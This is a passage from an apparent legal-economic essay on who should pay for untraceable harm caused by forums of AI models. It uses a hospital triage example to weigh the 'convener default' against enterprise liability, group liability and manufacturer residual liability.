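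However, testing is a poor way to find rare failures. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) reports a search for one kind of timing fault in 600 records of AI teams. It found none, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate extended to 0.61%. At that rate, a forum that makes 10,000 decisions a year would have 61 failures. By the same method, the hospital group would need about 18,400 test cases with no serious failures to establish that the rate was below 2 in 10,000, the rate of injury in the example. That is almost two years' worth of patients, and one of the models might change within weeks.

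Failures that depend on an unusual interaction are even harder to find. Suppose the double correction affects only patients with kidney disease and a borderline score, who make up one patient in 500. A test on 1,000 randomly chosen patients would have about a 14% chance of including none of them. The hospital group could add test cases for kidney disease, but only if somebody suspected a problem. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* suggests that it may be possible to predict from a forum's design which kind of failure is most likely. That could narrow the search, though the suggestion is based on a handful of cases.

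So the third premise is plausible for common failures and doubtful for rare ones. For rare failures, the convener's main advantage is that it can keep decisions out of the forum, which requires much less knowledge. If the hospital group can't tell how its forum treats pregnant patients, for example, it can send them straight to a doctor. But it has to recognise which groups it knows too little about, and the kidney patients might not have seemed unusual to anyone.

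### One forum, then five

The fourth premise compares the convener's precautions with everyone else's. In the hospital example, the alternatives are the independent check and retraining by one of the developers.

| | One forum: check | One forum: retraining | Five forums: checks | Five forums: retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $200,000 | $300,000 | $1,000,000 | $300,000 |
| Harm prevented | $500,000 | $200,000 | $2,500,000 | $1,000,000 |
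| Net saving | $300,000 | −$100,000 | $1,500,000 | $700,000 |
| Cost per dollar of harm prevented | $0.40 | $1.50 | $0.40 | $0.30 |

If only one forum uses the model, the convener is clearly the cheaper avoider, because retraining costs more than it saves. With four or more forums, retraining costs less per dollar of harm prevented, but the convener's checks still reduce total costs by more. Even if a thousand hospital groups used the model, each check would save a net $300,000, while retraining would save slightly less than $200,000 per forum.

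This result depends on how effective the two precautions are. With five forums, retraining would be the better precaution if it prevented more than 36% of the harm instead of 20%, or if the checks prevented less than 34% instead of 50%. The checks could easily fall below 34% if the hospital groups used another AI model for them and it made the same mistakes as the forum. Checks by doctors might avoid this problem, but they would probably cost more.

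The type of failure also matters. If a model misreads potassium results wherever it is used, its developer can fix the fault for every customer at once, while each convener would have to discover and work around it separately. If two sound models each apply the same correction to a blood test result, retraining either may not help, but the convener can solve the problem by labelling the figure. The premise is therefore much more convincing for harm that arises from combining models than for harm caused by a fault in an individual model. But when harm is untraceable, a court often can't tell which kind occurred.

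Even where checks are the better single precaution, it may be worth having developers retrain the model too. The fourth premise therefore shows at most that the convener should pay first if the law has to choose one party.

### Who can prevent the harm and who can pay

Kolt proposes a more practical criterion for dividing liability among the companies that design, operate and use AI agents. Liability would depend on how well each company could have prevented the harm and what resources it has to remedy that harm. Relevant evidence would include the company's access to information such as safety-test results, its power to alter an agent's design or operation, and its technical and financial resources. Kolt writes about AI agents in general and doesn't discuss conveners.

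The hospital group and the developers each partly meet the first part of the criterion. The group knows the patients and can change the forum, while the developers know more about their own models and can change those. The second part depends on who the convener is. A large hospital group can probably pay a $500,000 claim. A small clinic with the same forum would have the same seven levers, but a single claim might bankrupt it, and all three developers might be far richer.

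Calabresi's test for the cheapest cost avoider would treat the clinic and the hospital group the same if both could prevent the harm at the same cost. Kolt's criterion gives a reason to treat them differently, or at least to require the clinic to carry insurance. A convener that can't pay for the harm also has less reason to prevent it, because it can't lose more than it owns.

### Good records and convenient blame

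The convener default would make it less risky for a convener to keep records. Under a negligence rule, a transcript could help a patient prove that the hospital group ran its forum carelessly, so the group might prefer not to have one. Under the convener default, the group pays for untraceable harm however careful it was, so not having a transcript doesn't help it. A good transcript could save the group $500,000 by tracing the injury to one model.

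Good records needn't be expensive. Kolt notes that developers can design AI agents, unlike human agents, to record their activities automatically. Developers can also read their own models' intermediate reasoning, although it may not reflect how a model reached its answer. The hospital group could record what each model read and wrote, which version took part and how the forum combined the answers. These records would also help the group prevent future injuries.

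The hospital group saves the same $500,000 whether it blames the right model or the wrong one. It also keeps the log, hires the expert and decides which model to replace in a rerun. In *MAESTRO*, AI judges that examined the same results using the same definitions of failure sometimes disagreed about what had gone wrong. A convener could consult several such judges and present only a finding that blamed a model.

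Suppose $100,000 of expert work raised the chance of tracing an injury to a model from 20% to 50%, and so saved the hospital group $150,000 on average. The group would gain by paying for the work, and the developer might then spend a similar amount on its defence. Both sums would be what Calabresi calls tertiary costs, and no reduction in accidents would justify them.

A convener could design its forum to make it easier to blame one developer. If one model has the final say, a lawyer can more easily argue that its developer is responsible for every bad decision. The hospital group might therefore appoint one model as chair when a vote would be safer for patients. Gabison and Xian mention the opposite danger, that platforms hosting AI agents may exercise too little control because their liability can depend on how much they exercise. Kolt quotes a similar warning that operators could avoid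 liability "by failing to control the AI programs they operate".

The convener default largely removes the reason to supervise less, because the convener owes the same amount for untraceable harm however little control it exercised. But an organisation could try to avoid counting as the convener by having a vendor choose the models and write the rules. Kolt cites research suggesting that companies may deliberately spread responsibility along an AI supply chain.

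Legislators could give the convener less reason to blame a developer falsely by requiring it to prove that the harm came from one model, and by barring its claim unless it had kept a complete log. An independent expert could run the tests and report every result, including those that favoured the developer. If the hospital group had to pay the patient before proving its case, the dispute over the log would be between the group and the developer.

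## Enterprise liability and the convener

If a developer could prevent untraceable harm more cheaply than the convener, the developer should pay under the cheapest cost avoider argument. But the convener might still have to pay under *enterprise liability*, the principle that an enterprise should bear the losses characteristic of its activity, even if it did nothing wrong. On this view, a hospital group that triages thousands of patients with AI models should expect some serious mistakes and treat them as a running cost, like electricity.

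Lawyers also use the term "enterprise liability" for two other doctrines. One is industry-wide liability, as in *Hall v. Du Pont* (1972), where blasting caps had injured 13 children, who couldn't say which company had made them. They sued six manufacturers, which made up nearly the whole American industry, and the industry's trade association. The court reasoned that the defendants had jointly controlled the risk, because they followed the same safety practices and left some safety work to the association. If the children could show that one of the defendants had made the caps, each company would have to prove that it hadn't. This doctrine fits a forum badly, since the developers normally have no joint control over how the forum works.

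The other doctrine treats related companies as one, for example when one company runs a dangerous factory and a sister company keeps the profits. *A risk-based approach to assessing liability risk for AI-driven harms* (2024) uses "enterprise liability" in a similar sense, to mean that the members of a shared enterprise are jointly and severally liable. The argument for the convener default relies on the idea that an enterprise should pay for its own characteristic losses, and does not need either doctrine. That idea entered modern law through the workers' compensation schemes that Britain and the United States adopted around 1900.

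### A bottle, a drydock and a children's home

Gladys Escola, a waitress, was putting bottles of Coca-Cola into a restaurant refrigerator when one exploded and cut her hand deeply. In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co* (1944), the majority of the Supreme Court of California let her rely on *res ipsa loquitur*, the inference of negligence that also helped Joseph Ybarra that year. Justice Roger Traynor agreed that she should win, but he thought the bottling company should be liable even without negligence. He argued that a manufacturer can anticipate hazards that the public can't, and can insure against injuries and pass the cost on to the public. He would have applied the same rule when a supplier's carelessness caused a hidden defect in a component, or when nobody knew the cause.

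A convener that builds a forum from other companies' models is like a manufacturer that buys parts it can't fully inspect. But Traynor also criticised a rule that resembles the convener default. Shops were already liable to their customers for unsafe goods, even if they had been careful, and could then recover the money from the wholesaler or manufacturer. He called this "needlessly circuitous" and wanted customers to be able to sue the manufacturer directly. His criticism is stronger if the hospital group bought a finished forum from a vendor than if it wrote the procedure itself.

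Judge Henry Friendly gave a different justification in *Ira S. Bushey & Sons, Inc. v. United States* (1968), a decision of the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit. A Coast Guard ship was in a floating drydock in Brooklyn when a sailor named Lane came back drunk from shore leave. He turned three wheels on the drydock wall, which let water into the tanks on one side. The ship slid off its blocks, and parts of the drydock sank. The government argued that it owed the drydock's owner nothing because Lane hadn't been trying to serve his employer.

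The trial judge had made the government pay partly because he expected this to lead to more efficient use of resources, but Friendly doubted it would. The drydock's owner could have fitted locks to the valves, as most modern drydocks had, so leaving the loss with the owner might have prevented more accidents. Shipowners who had to pay could demand that drydocks fit locks, but Friendly thought this unlikely. He also did not think that a defendant should pay merely because it could better afford to.

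He still held the government liable, because he thought a business couldn't fairly disown accidents "characteristic of its activities". Sailors often drink on shore leave, and a crew crossing a drydock at night might well damage something. It didn't matter that nobody could have predicted what Lane would do to the valves. The government would have owed nothing if Lane had burned down the bar where he had been drinking, since the Coast Guard's work created no special risk there.

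*Bushey* shows most clearly that enterprise liability doesn't depend on finding the cheapest cost avoider. The court suspected that the drydock's owner was better placed to prevent the accident and made the government pay anyway. But Keating (2024) notes that only some American jurisdictions, such as California, use enterprise liability to decide which of an employee's acts an employer must answer for, while others keep older tests.

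In *Bazley v. Curry* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada held a non-profit foundation that ran homes for troubled children vicariously liable for an employee's sexual abuse of children in its care. The foundation had checked that he was suitable before hiring him. Justice Beverley McLachlin reasoned that those who introduce a risk into the community should bear the loss when someone gets hurt, even if they made reasonable efforts to prevent the harm. She considered this idea of fairness "capable of standing alone", although it helps that employers can often spread losses through insurance and higher prices. She also thought liability might encourage precautions that negligence law doesn't require.

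McLachlin limited this liability to cases where the enterprise had materially increased the risk, as the foundation did by giving its employee intimate authority over vulnerable children. An employer that had to pay for wrongs only coincidentally linked to the job would become an "involuntary insurer".

The three decisions don't go as far as the convener default. Escola's bottle was defective, and in the other two cases an employee had done something wrong. The convener default would also compensate the patient with the rare symptoms, even though everyone had taken care and nobody could have built a better forum.

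A comparison with human staff supports making the convener pay in some cases. The hospital group pays for a nurse's careless ranking, but it may owe nothing if three models make the same mistake. Kolt quotes Ayres and Balkin's principle that people shouldn't be able to reduce their duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI agent. Under this principle, the hospital group should pay the ECG patient, whose warning sign a competent nurse would have spotted. But the patient with the rare symptoms would have had no claim against a careful nurse, so replacing the nurse did not deprive that patient of a claim.

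### Prices, spreading and benefits

Scholars have defended enterprise liability on three separate grounds, and they don't all favour the same payer.

The economic argument for enterprise liability is that prices should reflect losses. The hospital group's forum causes $1,000,000 of harm a year, or $100 per decision. If patients bear that loss, the forum looks cheaper to the hospital group than it is. If the hospital group bears it, the group can compare the forum's full cost with the cost of using nurses or a single model. Emergency patients rarely compare prices, so including the loss in the price would mainly affect the hospital group and its funders.

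Loss spreading is meant to reduce what Calabresi called secondary costs. Here it would add $100 to each of 10,000 bills instead of leaving two patients with the whole loss. In *Guido Calabresi and the Construction of Contemporary American Legal Theory*, Hackney (2014) traces this idea to the legal realists, who wanted lawyers to consider the social setting and practical effects of legal rules. One of them, Fleming James, taught Calabresi at Yale and helped develop the theory behind strict product liability. Calabresi combined loss spreading with economics, and criticised economists who wouldn't accept that an extra dollar matters less to people who already have more.

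Suppose a developer that handled a billion requests a year paid instead of the hospital group. It could recover the $1,000,000 by raising its price by a tenth of a cent per request. That would spread the loss widely, but the hospital group would learn nothing about the cost of its forum, and banks and airlines would pay for triage injuries. The price argument is therefore a reason to make the convener pay, while loss spreading is a reason to make the developer pay, unless the developer charges more for medical uses.

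On fairness, Keating's *The Theory of Enterprise Liability and Common Law Strict Liability* (2001) describes a presumption that those who benefit from an activity should bear the cost of its characteristic accidental injuries, whether or not they were to blame. The cost shouldn't fall entirely on the injured person or be passed to unrelated activities. Keating's *The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability* (1997) argues that enterprise liability is fairer than negligence when an enterprise can spread the cost of non-negligent accidents among the people who benefit from the risk. This condition would rule out making airline customers pay for a triage error.

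The hospital group's patients benefit from the forum more than the group does, so Keating's principle doesn't require the group to absorb the whole loss. The group could compensate the injured patient and recover much of the cost from patients in general, through their bills or insurers. It already has financial dealings with both patients and developers, whereas a developer normally has none with patients.

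This argument for making the hospital group pay would hold even if someone else were the cheapest cost avoider. If retraining by the developer saved more than the independent checks, the hospital group would still run the forum and benefit from it, so Keating's reason for making it compensate the patient would be just as strong.

### Priest's objection

*The Invention of Enterprise Liability* (1985), by Yale law professor George Priest, is the best-known attack on the theory. According to Keating's *Products Liability As Enterprise Liability* (2017), Priest argued that modern American product liability began as enterprise liability in its purest form, and that this was a serious defect.

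Priest traced the theory to Fleming James and the contract law scholar Friedrich Kessler. Courts adopted their ideas rapidly in the 1960s. He identified three assumptions behind the theory: that manufacturers have much more power than consumers, that they are better able to insure, and that making them pay gives them the right incentives. In his view, these assumptions led unavoidably to absolute liability, because they gave courts no reason to stop at defective products. A knife manufacturer can bear the cost of a cut finger more easily than the cook can, even if nothing is wrong with the knife.

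Priest later argued that product prices are also a poor way to buy insurance. Every buyer pays the same amount towards it, but people with high incomes receive more when an injury stops them working. In the hospital example, a cleaner and a surgeon would each pay $100 towards triage injuries, but the surgeon could recover far more in lost earnings. Priest thought that people could usually get cheaper and better-suited cover from ordinary health and disability insurance. His criticism is strong if loss spreading is the only reason to make a convener pay, but weaker against Keating's argument, which concerns who should bear the cost as well as how widely to spread it.

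The worry about absolute liability exposes a gap in the convener default. Suppose two patients arrive when only one doctor is free. The forum correctly ranks the sicker patient first, and the other suffers a permanent injury while waiting. The forum's decision caused that injury in the sense that the opposite decision would have prevented it. Read literally, the default would make the hospital group pay for having too few doctors, even though the forum made the best possible choice.

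Legislators could avoid this by covering only wrong decisions, judged by what a fully informed doctor would have done with the staff available. The patient with the rare symptoms would still qualify, because a doctor who knew the true diagnosis would have acted sooner, but the second patient in the queue would not. Judging decisions with hindsight would limit the default while keeping it broader than negligence. Some disputes would remain, because experts would sometimes disagree about the right decision.

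### Hospitals that pay for their doctors

The closest precedent comes from American medicine. Many hospital doctors are independent contractors, so a patient harmed by malpractice (professional negligence) may have to sue the doctor instead of the hospital. *Enterprise Medical Liability and the Evolution of the American Health Care System* (Kenneth Abraham and Paul Weiler, 1994) proposed making hospitals liable for malpractice by their affiliated doctors and ending the doctors' personal liability.

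They thought hospitals were better placed to find patterns in injuries and change the procedures that caused them. Having a single defendant would also simplify lawsuits, because a hospital and several doctors would no longer hire separate lawyers to blame one another. Insurance premiums could track safety more closely, because a large hospital has enough claims for an insurer to judge its record, while one claim against a surgeon may be bad luck. Surgeons and obstetricians would also no longer face very high premiums of their own.

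The idea briefly had political support in 1993, when members of the Clinton administration considered placing liability on health plans. Doctors' organisations objected, partly because they feared that whoever paid for malpractice would also want to control how doctors practised. The administration's health bill kept only a demonstration project, and Congress never passed it. A rule that protects individual professionals from lawsuits can therefore still alarm them. It remains unclear whether this rule would have made patients safer, because the country never tried it on that scale.

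A forum raises some of the problems that Abraham and Weiler wanted to solve. Several contributors shape one patient's treatment, each can blame the others, and one organisation brought them together. The hospital group could also look for patterns across hundreds of deliberations, as a hospital can across hundreds of operations.

But under their proposal, a patient still had to prove negligence, meaning that somebody had given substandard care, so it would not have helped the patient with the rare symptoms. It would mainly have changed which defendant pays, while the convener default also changes what the victim must prove.

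Hospitals also have more influence over doctors than conveners have over models. A hospital can watch a surgeon operate, require more training or restrict the surgeon to simpler procedures. A convener can restrict what a model does in its own forum, but it can't retrain the model. Most of the benefit of a doctor's extra training goes to the one or two hospitals where that doctor works, whereas an improved model also benefits customers that didn't help pay for the improvement.

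The two rules also treat the other participants differently. Abraham and Weiler would have freed doctors from personal liability, while the convener default leaves developers open to recourse. This keeps some pressure on developers but allows some of the disputes that having a single defendant was supposed to prevent.

### Which enterprise created the risk?

Applying Keating's principle requires first identifying the activity that produced the injury. The kidney patient's injury could count as an accident of emergency triage, of discussion between AI models, or of selling models that sometimes make mistakes. The hospital group runs the triage and set up the discussion, but the developers sell the models. In *Bazley*, McLachlin quoted the legal scholar Patrick Atiyah's remark that "conduct can be correctly described at varying levels of generality", and she warned courts against letting important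 decisions depend on such descriptions.

Friendly faced a similar difficulty in *Bushey*, because an accident with unlocked valves is arguably as characteristic of running a drydock as of running a ship. He could still connect the loss with the government because Lane worked for it. The models in a forum have no employer. The convener resembles an employer because it selects the models, instructs them and can dismiss them, but many other organisations use each model at the same time.

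*Operational Agency* discusses shared platforms where agents absorb strategies from one another and the resulting harm may not be traceable to any one person's choices. The problem is harder there than in a forum, where a convener chose the members. That choice is the best reason for calling the forum the convener's enterprise, especially when the danger came from combining the models. It is a weaker reason when two models shared the fault before they joined.

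Developers also profit from the forum, and they may be richer than the convener. For example, a charity might run a forum that gives free advice on whether to appeal against a refused disability benefit, earning nothing while three developers collect a fee for every case. If a client loses the benefit because of bad advice, it seems hard to justify making the charity pay on the grounds that it profits from the forum.

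The courts haven't treated the absence of profit as decisive. The defendant in *Bushey* was the United States government, and the court in *Bazley* refused to exempt non-profit organisations. McLachlin accepted that a charity might not employ people for its own economic gain, but she thought it fairer for the foundation to bear the loss than for the child to, because the foundation had exposed him to the risk. A Canadian law firm's note on ehlaw.ca describes judges' concern that non-profits are badly placed to absorb the cost of liability without fault. The firm concludes that non-profits have no exemption but can insist on a rigorous test of the connection between the job and the wrong.

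McLachlin was comparing the foundation with an injured child. She didn't have to decide whether a richer company that also profited from the children's home should pay instead. The same reasoning would favour the charity's client over the charity, but it wouldn't settle whether the charity or the developers should pay. So the fairness argument is a good reason to make the convener compensate the victim first, but a much weaker reason to leave the whole loss with the convener. A right of recourse could make the developers contribute, but a small charity may be unable to negotiate one.

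### Making the whole group liable

The law could treat everyone behind the system as a single unit instead of choosing one enterprise to hold liable. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) observes that it will often be unclear who is liable for harm caused by even one agent.

David Vladeck, in *Machines Without Principals* (2014), considers driverless car accidents that nobody can trace to one company's mistake. He suggests holding the companies behind the car jointly liable as a "common enterprise", without working out what each did wrong. The idea comes from consumer protection law, where it applies to companies that operate together. Companies that design a car together share a project, but the developers in a forum may be rivals that don't know they are in the same forum. A court would have to stretch the idea of a common enterprise to include them.

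In 2019, an expert group appointed by the European Commission proposed a more precise test for companies that cooperate, by contract or a similar arrangement, to supply parts of a "commercial and technological unit". If a victim can prove that at least one part caused the harm in a way that creates liability, but not which part, all the potentially liable companies should be jointly and severally liable. Courts would consider whether the companies market the parts together, how technically interdependent the parts are, and how specific or exclusive the combination is.

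A triage forum meets these criteria only in part. Its models depend heavily on one another while they deliberate, but each developer sells its model separately and has a contract with the hospital group, not with the other developers. A ready-made product advertised as a combination of named companies' models would come closer to meeting the criteria. The criteria could help the patient harmed by the careless update if the missing tests were discovered but their effect remained uncertain. They would do little for the kidney patient, because neither model did anything that would create liability by itself.

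Anna Beckers and Gunther Teubner's *Three Liability Regimes for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) proposes vicarious liability for an AI agent acting on someone's behalf, enterprise liability for close associations of people and AI, and a compensation fund for interconnected systems in which nobody can isolate an individual contribution. A forum could fall into either of the last two classes. The hospital group and its signing nurse work closely with the models, which suggests enterprise liability, but the models' contributions may be impossible to separate, which suggests a fund. The convener's control over membership seems a good reason to prefer enterprise liability.

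In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind compare a group of AI agents to a company. Perhaps no single agent is fully responsible for what the group does, but corporate law already assigns liability to a firm as a group instead of to its individual employees. They infer that the law could create similar structures for groups of agents. They also want every agent in their proposed markets to have a verified legal owner who is answerable for its actions.

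The analogy with a company is helpful but incomplete. Employees can often be personally liable for their own wrongs, even when the firm is liable too. More importantly, a group of models, unlike a company, owns no assets. Somebody would have to give the forum money or insurance before it could compensate a patient, and the convener, which set it up, is the obvious candidate. The analogy therefore seems to imply that the convener should fund compensation, although Tomašev and colleagues don't propose that.

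Group liability would make the most difference when the convener can't pay. If a clinic with $100,000 owed a patient $500,000, joint and several liability would let the patient collect the remaining $400,000 from the developers. But a developer whose model was used in a thousand forums would guarantee the debts of a thousand conveners, most of which it had never assessed.

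## Would developers take less care?

Joint and several liability would give a developer good reason to improve its model, because it might have to pay for harm caused by any forum that used it. The convener default would weaken that incentive. Gabison and Xian raise this objection about orchestrators, the AI agents that hand out tasks to others, writing that liability on the orchestrator alone "does not incentivize the improvement of the subagents". Their point extends easily to a convener, since the three developers would not pay for untraceable injuries if the hospital group paid for all of them.

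Carbonara and colleagues' reply, that negligence law keeps people careful whoever bears the residual loss, holds only if courts can detect carelessness. A developer's most important precautions are research, testing and retraining, which happen out of sight. In *Liability for robots II*, Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021) think it would be hard to hold a manufacturer negligent for failing to develop a safer robot, because courts can't tell how much progress was worth paying for. When harm is untraceable, the court doesn't even know which developer to examine.

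The objection that developers would take less care is sound in principle. How much it matters depends on how often investigators can trace harm to one model, and on which rule the convener default would replace.

### How much tracing is enough

Retraining costs the developer in the hospital example $300,000 a year and prevents $1,000,000 of harm across five forums. Suppose the developer pays only for harm that investigators trace to its model. If investigators can trace a tenth of the harm that retraining would prevent, retraining saves the developer $100,000 in payments, which is less than it costs. Retraining pays for itself only if they can trace more than 30% of that harm.

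Now suppose the convener default leads all five hospital groups to run their independent checks. The checks catch half of the injuries that retraining would have prevented, so retraining prevents only $500,000 of harm. Retraining still costs less than that, but the developer won't retrain unless investigators can trace more than 60% of that harm. If they can trace only 50%, the developer would retrain without the checks but not with them.

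The threshold also depends on how many forums use the model:

Share needed = cost of retraining ÷ (number of forums × harm prevented in each)

| Forums using the model | Share needed without checks | Share needed with checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Impossible | Impossible |
| 2 | 75% | Impossible |
| 5 | 30% | 60% |
| 20 | 7.5% | 15% |
| 100 | 1.5% | 3% |

For a popular model, then, even poor tracing might be enough to keep the developer careful. And a model that misreads potassium results probably does so for customers who use it on its own, where the source of the error is obvious, so the developer has ordinary reasons to fix it. The worrying faults, such as a tendency to drop a correct answer when another model gives a different one, appear only when models are used together. A developer that sells mainly to single-model customers has little reason to remove those faults in training.

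The table is optimistic in one respect, because tracing harm to a model doesn't guarantee payment. Under negligence law, claimants also have to prove that the developer was careless. If they succeed half the time, investigators need to trace 60% of the harm in five forums instead of 30%, and once the checks are running, even tracing all of it would not be enough.

Whether developers would take less care depends on which rule the convener default is compared with. Under ordinary negligence law, developers already pay nothing for untraceable harm because the patient bears it, so the default wouldn't relieve them of any liability. It would weaken their incentives indirectly, by encouraging checks that make retraining less valuable. But it would also give an organisation with logs and experts $500,000 at stake in tracing each injury, so investigators would probably trace more of them. Nobody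 has measured which effect is larger. Moral hazard is therefore a weak reason to prefer American negligence law to the convener default, but a much better reason to prefer a rule that makes developers pay. In the EU, the effect on care would also depend on whether the default replaced patients' new claims against the makers of defective components or only added to them.

### Several companies and one loss

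The hospital group could ask each of the three developers to reimburse a third of any untraceable loss. This would restore some of the pressure on them, but a well-known result in economics implies that it can't restore all of it. In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmstrom (1982) studied groups whose members jointly produce one result. In *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of lecture notes on that article, Border (2004) describes the problem as how to pay members who can see the team's total output but not one another's effort.

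The core of the argument is short. Let the team produce *x*, and let member *i* receive a share *s*ᵢ(*x*), so that

*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ = *x*

Effort is efficient if each member works until a little more effort would cost as much as it adds to the team's output, *x*. But each member counts only its own share of the extra output. Every member would have to keep all of the extra output to choose the efficient level of effort, and their shares add up to only 100%. So as long as the members divide exactly what the team produces, at least one of them will do too little.

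In a forum, the joint result is the harm the companies avoid. If nobody runs checks, a developer that reimburses a third of the loss saves about $333,000 by retraining, which just covers the cost of retraining. If checks are in place, it saves only about $167,000, so it won't retrain.

Changing how the loss is shared doesn't help. Suppose nobody can trace any of the harm, and the hospital groups and this one developer divide the whole loss between them. With the checks running, the developer retrains only if it bears more than 60% of the loss. Once the model is retrained, each check prevents $400,000 of harm and costs $200,000, so a hospital group keeps running it only if it bears more than 50%. The two shares would have to add up to more than 110%, which is impossible. The companies could get round this by requiring the check in their contract, since a developer can find out whether a hospital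 group runs one. A hospital group would find it much harder to judge how well a developer had retrained its model.

Holmstrom's solution is for someone to run a scheme in which the payments don't balance. For instance, the hospital group could pay the patient $500,000 while each of the three developers paid another $500,000 to the state. Every company would then bear a cost equal to the whole loss. The developers couldn't pay the hospital group instead, because it would then make a profit of $1,000,000 on each injury. Guerra and colleagues describe a 2020 proposal by Shavell for automated vehicles that also sends damages to the state, and they object that injured people would have no reason to sue. That objection wouldn't apply here, because the patient would still collect from the hospital group.

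A developer might reasonably refuse to pay $500,000 for an injury its model did not contribute to. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, notes that Holmstrom's solution works for members who don't mind risk but not, in general, for those who do. He analyses a "massacre" contract, which punishes every member except one when the result is bad. Three competing AI companies seem unlikely to sign such a contract.

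But a convener knows more than the members of Border's team. It can record each model's first answer, before the models read one another's, and compare those answers with what happened to 10,000 patients a year. The comparison will show which model is wrong most often, and the convener can pay that model's developer less or replace the model. It won't prove who caused a particular injury, and while it is useful for common mistakes, it wouldn't reveal much about a fault that injures two patients a year.

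### What conveners can buy

A supporter of the convener default would reply that conveners will press developers to take care, much as a car company does with its brake suppliers. Conveners can pay more for safer models, choose other suppliers, demand indemnities (promises to cover a loss) or sue developers to recover what they paid.

In the hospital example, price alone won't lead to retraining if each group acts separately. Retraining costs $300,000 but saves a single group at most $200,000, or $100,000 if it already runs the check, and each group would prefer that the others pay.

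The developer could solve this problem itself by selling the retrained model as a separate, more expensive version. If it charged an extra $80,000 a year per forum, five buyers would bring in $400,000, and each would still gain $20,000 with its own check running. A group that didn't pay would keep the old version. Companies finance many improvements this way, so the free-rider problem isn't a decisive objection to the convener default.

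Buyers would have to believe that the new version is safer, and they would struggle to confirm it. Without the checks, retraining would cut injuries in the five forums from ten a year to eight. Numbers this small vary a lot by chance, so the hospital groups would need about 18 years of records with the old model and another 18 with the new one before the expected difference was twice its standard error. Test cases would give results much sooner, but only for faults that somebody had thought to test for.

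Guerra and colleagues make a similar point about robots. A manufacturer can easily measure how much an operator uses a robot and charge accordingly, so a liable manufacturer can pass the cost on to the operator through the price. A liable operator can't pass the cost back as easily, because it can't see the quality of what it is buying. They suggest that an operator might require the manufacturer to provide insurance against losses from poor quality. That would also help a convener, which wouldn't have to take a developer's word about safety if the developer had promised to reimburse losses when it was wrong.

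### What developers' contracts say

Developers' standard terms mostly limit their liability instead. In *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, Newman and Sawicki (2026) examined the online terms of 86 widely available tools. Of these, 84.9% purported to rule out negligence claims, and 97.7% excluded or limited warranties. A substantial majority also tightly capped damages and ruled out whole categories of them. In 88.4%, the provider could change the terms but the user couldn't. American courts generally enforce waivers of negligence claims, although Newman and Sawicki think it unclear whether they would enforce the broadest versions, which disclaim all liability for someone's use of a tool.

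These clauses would bind a hospital group that had accepted them, but not the patient, who never agreed to them. If a former employee of a developer revealed the skipped tests after the group had compensated a patient, the group would have its proof but might have signed away its claim. The convener default leaves conveners free to seek recourse, but that is of little use to a convener whose contract has already removed that freedom.

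Caps would have a similar effect. The Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing* (2023) examined the terms developers then offered to businesses building on their models. Every developer in the comparison limited its liability to $200 or whatever the business had paid. If the hospital group paid one developer ten cents per triage decision, its fees would come to $1,000 a year. Under a cap of one year's fees, it could recover at most $1,000 from that developer for a $500,000 injury.

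The convener may even have to reimburse the developer. Virtually all the terms Newman and Sawicki studied contain indemnities in the provider's favour, though the two discuss these mainly in connection with copyright. The broadest clause the Future of Life Institute found in 2023 was Anthropic's, which required businesses that accessed its models through an API to indemnify it against essentially any claim related to that access, even if they hadn't broken its terms. If a court enforced a clause like that, a patient could prove which model caused an injury and win against its developer, and the hospital group would still have to pay. The tracing thresholds would then be irrelevant, because the developer wouldn't pay for traced harm either.

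Developers do change their terms to take on some of their customers' legal risk when customers want it badly enough. According to the law firm Proskauer, Anthropic announced in December 2023 that it would indemnify its business customers against copyright claims over their authorised use of its services. OpenAI and Microsoft made similar commitments. But copyright claims worried many business customers at once, whereas few of them run triage forums. A large hospital group might negotiate better terms than the standard ones on a developer's website, but such contracts are usually private, so it is hard to know how often that happens.

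### Reputation, competition and small developers

Developers have commercial reasons to be careful even if they never pay damages. Reputation is probably one of the weaker ones here, because after a bad triage decision the newspapers would name the hospital, and each developer could point out that two other models were also involved.

Competition looks more promising. A forum already has several suppliers, so a convener can drop one with less disruption than a business that depends on a single model. Making the convener pay for harm that can't be traced to one model also gives it a reason to look for better suppliers. But conveners will select for what they can measure, and a replacement may share the old model's faults, since models from different companies often have the same ones.

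Some developers have too little money for liability to influence them much. A start-up with $100,000 loses the same $100,000 whether its model causes one $500,000 injury or ten. Making it pay instead of the hospital group would leave patients worse off without making the start-up much more careful. Guerra and colleagues add that a manufacturer that has gone out of business won't respond to liability at all. A developer that gives its model away is also a difficult case, because it earns nothing from the forum and may not know that the forum exists. In all these cases, it is more useful to hold a solvent convener liable. Liability also gives the convener a reason to hesitate before using a model that nobody takes responsibility for.

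### Making the manufacturer pay

The most developed alternative to the convener default is *manufacturer residual liability*, which Guerra and colleagues propose for robots. Under this rule, the manufacturer pays for every accident that no negligent operator or victim caused, including those caused by what they call design limitations, where a robot meets a situation nobody foresaw. The case of the patient with the rare symptoms would be an example.

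In their model, *x* and *y* are the care taken by the operator and the victim, *w* and *z* are their activity levels, *p*(*x*, *y*) reflects how likely an accident is, *L* is the loss, and *r* is what the manufacturer spends on developing the robot. The expected harm is

*w* × *z* × *p*(*x*, *y*) × *L* ÷ *r*

Research reduces the harm from every use of the robot, because a safer algorithm stays safer however often people run it. If operators and victims are careful, the manufacturer bears all the harm, so it chooses *r* to minimise

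*r* + (*w* × *z* × *p* × *L*) ÷ *r*

The manufacturer's best choice is *r* = √(*w* × *z* × *p* × *L*). This is also the best choice for society, given how much people use the robot, because the manufacturer now receives the whole benefit of its research. Suppose spending $1 million would leave $16 million of harm. The manufacturer does best by spending $4 million, which reduces the harm to $4 million and the total of spending and harm from $17 million to $8 million. If it weren't liable for these accidents, it wouldn't have this reason to spend the extra $3 million.

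Guerra and colleagues also claim that safer robots would become cheaper. The price has to cover expected liability, so a manufacturer with total costs of $8 million can undercut one with total costs of $17 million, and buyers who care only about price will end up with the safer robot. Beyond a certain point, however, more spending on safety raises the price. A manufacturer that spent $8 million on safety would reduce the harm to $2 million, but its total costs would rise to $10 million, so its robot would be safer but more expensive than the one with total costs of $8 million. The argument also assumes a highly competitive market.

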